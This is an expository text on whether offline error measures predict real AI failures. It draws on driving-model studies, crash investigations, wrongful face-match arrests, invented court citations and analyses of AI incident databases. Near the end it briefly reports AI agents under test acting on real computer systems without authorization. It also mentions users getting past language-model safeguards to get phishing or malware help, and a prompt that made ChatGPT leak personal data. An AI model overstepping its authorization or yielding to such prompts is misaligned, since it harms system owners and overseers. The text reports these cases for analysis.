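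Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a network's errors on recorded images predict how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in a simulated town, saved each at several stages of training, and had each saved version attempt 25 trips through traffic. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. They then correlated each network's steering error on recorded images with the share of trips it completed, in a town and weather that were new to the networks.

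In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the exercise with 82 models on 36 longer routes. They scored driving mainly by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The table gives the size of each correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Study | Error measured on recordings | Measure of driving | Correlation |
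|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| | Squared error, with disturbances to the steering | Trips completed | 0.54 |
| | Squared error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| | Absolute error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.61 |
| | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Trips completed | 0.65 |
| | Share of frames with a large relative error | Trips completed | 0.64 |
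| Aich and colleagues | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Driving score | 0.22 |
| | Share of frames with a large relative error | Driving score | 0.56 |
| | Error weighted by uncertainty | Driving score | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.39 means squared error accounts for about 15% (0.39²) of the variation in completed trips. Two of the networks had the same squared error in the unfamiliar town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another comparison, stronger regularization (a way to stop a network from memorizing its training data) halved the error in the familiar town but lowered the success rate from 92% to 76%.

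The correlations in the first study apply only to the better half of the networks, because Codevilla and colleagues dropped the half with the largest errors. Narrowing the range this way usually weakens a correlation. The figure of 0.39 therefore measures how well squared error distinguishes among the better networks, and squared error may be more useful for identifying the worst ones.

Side cameras and disturbed steering helped because they supplied images of the road as seen from a car that is off course. A network receives such images as soon as it makes a mistake, but a good driver rarely produces them, so a recording of good driving doesn't test whether the network can recover.

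Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar average errors. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second network's recorded steering angles included a large but brief error in a bend, which hardly affected its average. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over successive frames, did not improve the correlation, although the researchers had expected these changes to catch dangerous mistakes better.

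Aich and colleagues propose a measure that gives more weight to frames where the network's output is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same frame with random parts switched off, then multiply the frame's error by a power of the variance of the outputs. The measure's correlation with the driving score was 0.69, which was 0.08 above the best earlier measure, and it rose to 0.80 when they used several separately trained networks to estimate the uncertainty. On a small remote-controlled car outdoors, however, the unweighted error in steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score than the weighted error did.

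A correlation across networks doesn't show whether testing on a recording would have exposed a particular failure. To compare results scenario by scenario, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, generated 50 simulated drives. They tested two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, both on recordings of each drive and while steering the simulated car. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the driving test if the car stayed within about a meter of the center of its lane.

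| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed on the recording, failed at the wheel | 22 | 17 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |
| Failed on the recording, passed at the wheel | 0 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur each passed 26 drives when tested on recordings, but when steering the simulated car, Autumn failed 22 of its 26 and Chauffeur failed 17. In one of the failed drives, every steering angle was off by less than a degree, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the center of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up. Under their thresholds, no individual output in that drive would count as an instance-wise error. The high failure rates mean little, because both networks had learned from real video and some of the simulated drives had snow or fog. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*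 (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reached the same conclusion.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) takes the pessimistic view that nobody can anticipate the causal chain from small individual errors to a failure. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, partly disagree, arguing that Ul Haq and colleagues missed many errors because of how they measured them. The correct steering angles came from an autopilot that had taken a different path, so its images didn't match the network's. The average error also covered the whole drive, including long stretches in which nothing went wrong. If a network is off by 1° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last three, its average error is 1.45°, which passes, even though the car goes off the road in those last three seconds.

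Stocco and colleagues retrained the same two network designs for a small remote-controlled car on an 11-meter track and for a simulated copy of it. To cause failures, they applied ImageNet-C-style image corruptions, such as fog and blur. For each failure, they examined only the last three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct steering angle from the most similar training image of that part of the track.

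| Car and network | Agreement between image test and driving | Failures missed, of 18 | False alarms, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 94% | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated, Chauffeur | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Physical, Autumn | 83% | 2 | 4 |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 86% | 0 | 5 |

For the last row, one line of the published table lists two missed failures, but the table's totals and the text both give none. When they averaged over the whole drive, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, the image test missed 11 of 18 failures for the simulated Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur.

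In these experiments, the network usually made large errors over many frames just before the car left the track. But a tester can identify the last three seconds before a failure only after it has happened, so the result explains failures well but is weaker evidence that a tester could have predicted them from a recording. The false alarms on the physical car are also evidence that large errors do not always lead to trouble. In some of them, the network had driven differently from the human, for example by turning a few frames earlier, and the car stayed on the track.

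### Three crashes cited as reasons to test

Tian and colleagues cited real accidents, one of them fatal, as a reason for building DeepTest. Tian's later thesis lists three, with a brief cause for each: "rain fall" for a car in a Hyundai competition in 2014, "failed to estimate speed" for a Google car in 2016, and "image contrast" for a Tesla in 2016. Whether better testing could have prevented these accidents depends on what went wrong in each.

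The Hyundai crash happened during a contest in South Korea, and the public evidence comes from journalists rather than a safety agency. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Korean Competition Shows Weather Still a Challenge for Autonomous Cars*, four of twelve teams reached the final round, and it rained on the second day. Jalopnik's *This Is How Bad Self-Driving Cars Suck In The Rain* compared one car's runs on the dry day and the wet day, with the same equipment and software. HuffPost UK's *Self Driving Cars In The Rain Turn Into Sliding Death Traps* describes a car that almost hit a light pole and then crashed. According to the same article, the teams blamed poor visibility more than difficulty controlling the car on a wet road.

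The contrast between the two days makes rain a very likely cause, but it doesn't show which part of the car failed. A wet lens, stray reflections, or a network error on a usable image could each produce the same swerve. If a network was at fault, it probably erred on many frames, since the rain affected the whole run. This case is the closest of the three to the kind of failure DeepTest is designed to find.

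Tian's table lists the cause of the Google collision as a failure to estimate speed, but according to the comment beside that entry, the car assumed a bus would let it merge. Google's accident report to California's motor vehicle department supports the comment. On February 14, 2016, in Mountain View, the car had stopped in a wide lane because of sandbags around a storm drain. As it moved back towards the center of the lane at under 2 mph, it touched the side of a bus passing at about 15 mph. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop.

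The car's software detected the bus, but both the software and the car's own driver wrongly predicted that the bus driver would yield. This was an ordinary traffic situation that Google intended the car to handle. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to expect buses to yield less often. A label on a single image could not have marked this error, because the right prediction depended on a decision the bus driver had not yet made when the car began to move.

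The Tesla crash killed the car's driver near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. Tian quotes a report that "the camera failed to recognize the white truck against a bright sky", and Tesla gave a similar account at the time. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the car's driver assistance system to identify a truck crossing its path, and that it did not identify this one (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck*, 2017).

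The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The car driver had his hands on the wheel for about 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Autopilot's design contributed, because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system on roads where Tesla advised against it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that automatic braking systems of that time were designed to prevent rear-end collisions and could not be expected to handle crossing traffic.

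The camera may well have missed the truck, but labeling it correctly might not have saved the driver if the system wasn't designed to brake for crossing traffic. A test with white trucks against bright skies would have checked a capability that the maker didn't claim the product had.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

The best-documented case of errors by an automated driving system is missing from Tian's table. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

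| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
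| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg almost six seconds before the impact, early enough to stop, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It gave her a series of wrong labels, although "bicycle" was partly right because she was pushing one. The labels came from software that combined radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, so these errors weren't the outputs of one network on one image.

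The changes of label did more damage than any one of the labels. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Herzberg had been moving steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as if she had just appeared. It then assumed that she would stay where she was if she was labelled an "other object", or continue along her lane if she was labelled a vehicle or bicycle. If the network had labelled her a vehicle in every frame, it would have been wrong every time, but the software could have used her earlier positions to predict that she was crossing.

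Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so a correct label alone might not have prevented the crash.

The software finally detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake immediately. To avoid sudden braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, during which the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software began slowing the car gradually and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

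Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what the delay cost. At 43 mph (19.2 m/s), the car covers 23 m in 1.2 seconds. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s². If it had reached that rate at once, the speed at impact would have been

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 m/s,

or about 15 mph. The actual speed was 39 mph. If it had braked at the same rate 2.6 seconds before impact, when the "bicycle" label first appeared, the car would have stopped with more than 20 m to spare. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so both figures are optimistic.

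Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving. This left the operator as the only safeguard. She had been watching her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against the complacency that comes from monitoring an automated system. It also mentioned Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The crash would not have happened as it did without the wrong labels, but Uber's engineers had chosen how the car would respond to them. A tester who scored each classification separately would have found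 the errors but missed that changing an object's label erased its history.

### Cruise and later recalls

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

An analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent separated these two stages. The other driver caused the first collision, and the Cruise car had little time to avoid the second. The dragging happened because the system misjudged where the pedestrian was and classified the event as a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over was a reasonable response to that wrong output, since Cruise had programmed the car to clear the traffic lane after a minor side impact. After a frontal collision with a person, it should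 have stayed where it was.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. In its filing with NHTSA, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three from the discussion of error-free tests, a company would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than this estimate. Few developers could find an error this rare through road testing alone.

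Later recall filings describe failures that recur in one kind of situation:

- Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025, after one of its robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had predicted that the other car would pull out from the side of the road into its lane, but the car stopped. As in Google's 2016 crash, the software had detected the other vehicle and made a wrong prediction about it.
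- Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in the same month because earlier software could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating a series of such low-speed collisions for a year.
- In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that might pass a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 cases.

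The failures with barriers and school buses resemble group-level errors, because the software repeatedly handled one class of object badly. But the filings describe the vehicle's behavior, which can have several causes. A car that passes a school bus may have failed to recognize the flashing lights, had no view of them, or recognized them and applied the wrong rule. A network erred on its input only in the first case.

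An investigation may also begin without any sign of a wrong output. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo reported that its car had braked hard. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car was cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time. A car may be going too fast for such a street even if it recognizes a child as soon as the child comes into view.

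### Arrests after a false face match

When a person decides what to do with an output, there is at least one more chance to catch an error. Police missed that chance in several wrongful arrests in the United States.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, though he had not been there. Kashmir Hill described the case in *The New York Times* in June 2020. A state police examiner had used a blurred still from the shop's security video to search a database, which returned Williams's old driver's license photograph as a possible match. The resulting document carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest.

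A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six pictures and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to obtain a warrant. They held him for about 30 hours.

A false match like this is not necessarily an error in the sense of f(x) ≠ y. A database search usually returns a list of similar faces for an examiner to consider, and at most one of them can be the right person. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong. The system works as intended only if its users treat each candidate as somebody to rule out.

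The line-up could not provide independent confirmation, though it seemed to. The software had chosen Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and the contractor then judged the same resemblance, so the software's error made hers more likely. Two networks can share a mistake in the same way in differential testing.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Face recognition software had matched an image from a gas station video to an eight-year-old photograph of her, and the victim picked the same photograph from a line-up. The suspect in the video was not visibly pregnant. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software, and banned line-ups that use photographs from face recognition searches.

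That explanation is convincing for the arrest, since a detective who compared the suspect with Woodruff in person could have decided not to arrest her. But without the false match, no detective would have had reason to consider her. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, and false match rates differ between demographic groups, though we can't tell from a single false match whether that difference caused it.

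In each of the two cases, the software had to return a wrong candidate only once. The later mistakes were human, and they followed the same pattern in both investigations. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that it knew of at least eight people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match, and that in most of these cases officers had skipped a basic step such as checking an alibi. Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

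Hoffmann argues that tests and performance standards can reduce the AI system's failures but don't address the limits of human oversight. Better algorithms should make false matches rarer, but they may also make officers more willing to trust the matches that remain.

### Invented citations in court

Errors in a language model's text do harm when someone relies on the text without checking it. This is unusually easy to study in court filings, because opposing lawyers have a motive to look up every citation and the judge records the result.

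The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from the federal court in Manhattan in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and their brief cited court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They went back to ChatGPT and submitted the text it generated as copies of the decisions.

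The prompt asked for real cases, so each invented decision lies outside the set of acceptable answers A(x) and is an instance-wise error. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. He had used the model as the oracle for its own output, and that kind of check misses errors the model repeats. Looking up the cases in a legal database would have exposed all the invented ones within minutes.

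Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check the filing and, above all, for standing by the invented decisions after the airline and the court questioned them. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem at once.

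Other lawyers have continued to make the first of these mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material from an AI system. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025, when several new ones were arriving each day. The cases come from many countries, and people without a lawyer filed a large share of them.

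The number of cases doesn't give the models' error rate. One case may contain a single invented citation or dozens, and the database leaves out every correct citation, every error caught before filing, and every error no court noticed. If the share of invented citations fell by half while four times as many people used the models for legal research and checked the citations no more carefully, the number of cases would still double.

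## What incident records say about errors and attackers

A crash investigation or a court ruling can trace one failure to a wrong output, but it can't show how often failures in general result from errors without an attacker. Researchers estimate this by classifying the cases in public collections of incidents. Hoffmann regards the AI Incident Database as the most comprehensive of these collections. In three separate classifications of its incidents, most involved no hostile intent, but the share that involved a system's mistake ranged from a quarter to a half.

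### How the database is built

The database opened in November 2020. Its launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, lists a trading algorithm that caused a "flash crash" in 2010, an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a wrongful arrest in 2019 after a false face match. Members of the public submit cases, and editors link each one to news reports.

The database defines an incident as any alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the narrower definitions in recent laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, counts only harm that has occurred, not near misses. Because the database accepts alleged harm, no court or agency has to confirm what happened.

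Aviation operators have long had to report incidents, and investigators publish their findings. Pittaras and McGregor point out in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that AI had no such requirement, so outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Sidhu and colleagues show that the term covers only a few extreme events, such as a death after someone gains unauthorized access to a model.

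As with the court cases about invented citations, the number of incidents doesn't measure the number of errors, because a single entry can describe one chatbot answer or many related events that the press treated as one story. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, covered more than 18,000 people. In an incident count, a story of that size has the same weight as a chatbot's false statement about one person.

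### Three counts of the same database

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, first interviewed 16 people who build software around existing AI models, and drew up a list of the problems that worried them. They then downloaded all 874 incidents in the database on January 13, 2025, and two of them independently assigned each incident to one or more of these problems. After the first 100 incidents, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

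κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would make them agree half the time, a kappa of 0.71 means that they agreed on about 86% of cases. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

| Kind of problem | Incidents | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
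| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |

Four further codes, for problems with data, occur 115 times. That makes 1,350 codes for 874 incidents, or about 1.5 each, so the categories overlap. Gao and colleagues don't report how many incidents have both the reliability code and the malicious-use code. Between 198 and 440 incidents, or 23% to 50%, therefore involved a reliability problem without malicious use, depending on whether all or none of the 242 malicious-use incidents also had the reliability code. The annotators recorded no malicious use in 632 incidents, or 72%.

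A second coding uses categories that MIT researchers devised for AI risks. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, in a copy from July 2026, lists 988 incidents: 560 unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 classed as other. It places 253 (26%) under "lack of capability or robustness".

That is half the share that Gao and colleagues found for reliability, but much of the gap may come from how incidents were coded. The MIT totals are consistent with one main heading per incident, so a chatbot's invented fact goes under false or misleading information (105 incidents) and a biased decision may go under unfair discrimination (115). Adding both to the 253 gives 473 incidents, or 48%, which is close to Gao and colleagues' figure. The match is rough because a system can discriminate as its designers intended, in which case its output isn't a mistake.

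*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that sorted the incidents, which uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet. In one call, the model summarizes the reports on an incident and chooses the categories, with a short justification. In a second call, it rates the severity of the harm without the original reports, because commentary in them had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings for around 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. MIT, which publishes the results as an AI Incident Tracker, reports that the tool's classifications now match an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts' classifications match each other.

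A small misclassification rate can distort the count of a rare category. If 20 of the 988 incidents really were attacks on an AI system, and the model classified all 20 correctly but also put 3% of the others in that category, it would list 49 attacks, 29 of them false. The same 3% would barely affect the totals for intentional and unintentional incidents. The published coding may also be incomplete. MIT describes its tracker as covering every incident, but Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database, which held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

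Hoffmann made the third count at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. She had derived her explanations of how AI causes harm from incidents that earlier researchers had not chosen at random. To check them, she drew a random sample of 200 from the whole database. AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200, far more than any other mechanism. The standard error of a share p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which puts the 95% range for the database as a whole at

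0.445 ± 1.96 × √(0.445 × 0.555/200) = 38% to 51%.

Her category of AI failure includes declining performance as well as errors, malfunctions and bias. In 48 incidents, either somebody misused an ordinary AI system or a developer had built one to do harm, but the reports didn't reveal which. She counted these separately from the cases in which she could tell.

| Count | Incidents | Who coded them | System's own mistake | Hostile or deliberate |
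|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 874 | Two researchers | 440 (50%) | 242 (28%) |
| MIT categories | 988 | A language model | 253 (26%) | 416 (42%) |
| Hoffmann | 200, drawn at random | One researcher | 89 (45%) | At least 48 (24%) |

None of the middle figures is a count of wrong outputs. Hoffmann's examples show how the boundary can shift in either direction. In one, a testing company used voice recognition to detect people who had taken an English test for somebody else, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government canceled visas on that basis. Hoffmann uses the case to illustrate failed human oversight, though it began with many doubtful outputs from the software.

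Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to the predicted number of customers. The algorithm apparently worked as designed, but it left employees with unpredictable hours and incomes. A coder would probably call the incident unintentional because nobody intended that harm, even though every output may have been correct. We therefore can't assume that all 560 unintentional incidents in the MIT coding involved errors.

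### Attacks on a network and crimes committed with one

The figures for deliberate harm include both attacks on networks and crimes committed with them. An attacker makes a network give a wrong output, or makes it reveal or do something its developers tried to prevent. When someone uses a network to commit a crime, it usually does what they ask. If a fraudster asks for a recording that sounds like a company's chief executive and gets a convincing one, the output is right by the fraudster's standard. Testing for errors wouldn't prevent this fraud, and a more accurate network would make it easier.

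Gao and colleagues' malicious-use category includes both people who steal training data from a model and people who generate harmful content with it. The MIT categories better separate attacks on AI systems from misuse of them. The July copy has 283 incidents under "malicious actors and misuse", of which 193 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 84 concern disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. Attacks on AI systems belong under privacy and security, which has 76 of the 988 incidents (8%), including some accidental leaks of personal data. So at most 8% of incidents are classified mainly as attacks on AI systems, while 42% count as intentional.

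This ceiling isn't a strict limit on the number of attacks, since an attack might be coded under its result, such as toxic content or fraud. But it shows that treating the 416 intentional incidents as attacks on networks would be misleading. An intentional incident need not involve a hostile person. The AI Incident Database defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and one of its examples is an AI system programmed to show bias. The main cause is coded as a human for only 281 incidents and as "other" for eight, so at least 416 − (281 + 8) = 127 of the intentional incidents must have the AI system as the main cause.

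Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, looked only at systems that produce text, images, sound or video. They gathered 499 incidents from two databases, and two of them coded each incident by hand for every problem that had contributed to it. The totals include:

- 198 incidents of malicious use, such as fraud, defamation or fake pornography;
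- 80 in which somebody used AI without disclosing it, or where people didn't want it;
- 56 in which a model presented false information as fact;
- 36 in which the output failed to meet users' expectations, for example because it was gibberish;
- 19 in which a model misbehaved because of prompts written to make it do so.

Malicious use was about ten times as common as successful hostile prompting, and false statements were about three times as common. The 19 cases of successful hostile prompting are the closest in this list to an attacker causing an unwanted output.

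Malicious or unwelcome use most often hurt people who had never used the system, such as the subject of a fake video. False information was the most common source of harm to people who did use a system. In the cases about invented court citations, Li and colleagues usually recorded both the model's false statement and the user's failure to check it, and considered both necessary for the harm.

According to Hoffmann, most attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments and did no harm outside them. In one, security researchers showed that they could exploit flaws in Tesla's Autopilot to make a car accelerate or veer into the oncoming lane. In another, a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT reproduce phone numbers and addresses from its training data. Most attacks outside experiments were attempts to get past a language model's safeguards, often to get help with phishing or malware.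 The records therefore contain many accidents and some demonstrated attacks involving the image networks that most testing research studies, but little evidence of criminals altering road signs.

A few cases fit neither description. Organized groups have repeatedly reported posts by minority creators on TikTok, because the platform sometimes removes a post automatically once enough users complain. If the post broke no rule, its removal was a wrong decision that hostile people caused on purpose. Hoffmann counts this as misuse, not an attack, although the creator loses the post either way.

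### What companies report about attacks

Companies have little reason to publicize attacks on them, so press reports are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined published reports with cases they collected themselves, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The database is too small to show how often attacks happen, but it is some evidence that attackers often have easier options than computing an adversarial example.

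In another paper of the same year, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out whether the six attacks that researchers study most would be feasible against real systems. All six were feasible under some conditions, but researchers often assume that the attacker knows more about the system than an outsider could usually find out. Such a survey measures exposure to attack, and companies may be exposed to attacks that nobody attempts.

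IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 covers 600 organizations, of which 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications. IBM chose only organizations that had suffered a data breach, so the figure for companies in general is presumably lower. The AI breaches most often came through compromised apps, plug-ins or other connected software. The model may give correct outputs throughout such a breach.

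Developers worry about attackers at least as much as about unreliable models. Gao and colleagues asked 86 developers to rate the importance of different risks, and 87% rated malicious use as very or extremely important, the same share as for reliability and robustness. On a scale from 1 to 5, malicious use averaged 4.35 and reliability and robustness averaged 4.27. Irresponsible or unintended use had the lowest average, 4.21, though it occurs in more of the incidents the researchers coded than malicious use does. The ratings don't measure how often the developers had seen an attack, and a developer may reasonably prepare for a rare attack that would do serious harm.

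### The trend from 2021 to 2025

MIT reports that the share of incidents in the database due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share of intentional incidents rose every year. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of the total. The share involving systems that generate video, voices or images also grew, and is now around half of all reported incidents.

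A falling share doesn't mean that networks make fewer mistakes in use. If a database received 60 reports of errors among 100 incidents in one year and 90 among 300 in a later year, the share would fall from 60% to 30% while the number of reported errors rose by half. Tools for making fake images and voices also became much easier to obtain during these years, which is enough to explain a rise in deliberate harm. The trend is therefore good evidence that reports of crimes committed with AI have grown faster than reports of AI errors, but only weak evidence of how reliable any particular kind of network is.

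Velázquez and colleagues analysed 639 incidents involving AI of every kind and found that most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that malicious use was the most common cause of generative AI incidents. This difference affects how we should use older studies, because the claim that most AI failures happen without an attacker may be true of cars and face recognition but false of image generators.

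In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had acted on real computer systems without authorization. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each failure was a sequence of actions rather than one wrong output, and no outside attacker was involved, so these incidents fit with neither the single errors nor the attacks. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) had argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need an agent's activity logs to explain such events, and that public databases usually lack them.

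### Limits of the counts

Every count above starts from what journalists and volunteers chose to report. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many incidents that attract attention or relate to current debates, and probably too few of the less spectacular kind. To see how much this could matter, let h be the true share of incidents with deliberate harm, and let the press be k times as likely to report one of these as any other incident. The share in the database is then

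kh / (kh + 1 − h).

The MIT coding attributes 42% of recorded incidents to deliberate harm. If deliberate harm is five times as likely as other harm to make the news, the true share is about 13%. If it is a fifth as likely, perhaps because victims of fraud keep quiet, the true share is about 78%. Nobody has measured this ratio, k, and it probably changes from year to year. It is close to impossible to estimate for small errors, because newspapers don't report that a photo application labeled one bird as an airplane.

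The reports also leave out technical details. TIME notes that accounts of online scams tend to name the platform where a scam spread but not the tool used to make it. Some of the systems aren't deep neural networks. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide, based on a questionnaire, how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and calculated the wrong hours for more than 19% of those in the program. Hoffmann rightly counts this as an AI failure, but neuron coverage can't be used to test the algorithm because it has no neurons.

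Pittaras and McGregor designed a coding scheme to recover such details. For each incident, it records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders mark each label as "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is only probable. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page (short for goals, methods and failures) lists convolutional neural networks, the usual kind for images, as known in 47 incidents and potential in 39. It also lists regression, a simpler statistical method, as potential in 24 incidents and conditional logic (if-then rules) as potential in 20.

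The same page gives the most common technical causes, and two of them look at first like the difference between instance-wise and group-level errors:

| Technical cause | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 |

A generalization failure can be an instance-wise error or a group-level one. A network fails to generalize when it does badly on inputs unlike its training data, and this may affect one strange photograph or every photograph taken at night. Distributional bias is closer to a group-level error, but the table doesn't show how many generalization failures also followed a pattern. This coding also includes far more incidents with self-driving cars (37) than with chatbots (18), so we can learn little from it about the kinds of system that dominate recent reports.

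The other codings don't separate the two kinds of error either. Hoffmann's category of AI failure includes both a single malfunction and a systematic bias. Gao and colleagues put biased output together with violent or sexual output, which may occur only once. The MIT categories include "unequal performance across groups", but at most 84 of the 988 incidents can belong there, because it isn't among the five largest subheadings and the smallest of those has 84. It also concerns groups of people, so a car that repeatedly drives into chains and gates would presumably count under lack of capability, although it makes errors across a class of objects.

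Researchers therefore can't use these records to test Tian's statement that group-level errors relate to many notorious failures without an attacker, or to support a similar claim about instance-wise errors. Even with a random sample of incidents instead of Tian's six chosen cases, they would need each system's outputs on many similar inputs, which news stories seldom contain. COMPAS is an exception because ProPublica obtained thousands of scores and found that the algorithm wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in the database of wrongful arrests after a false face match, but those reports describe individual matches.
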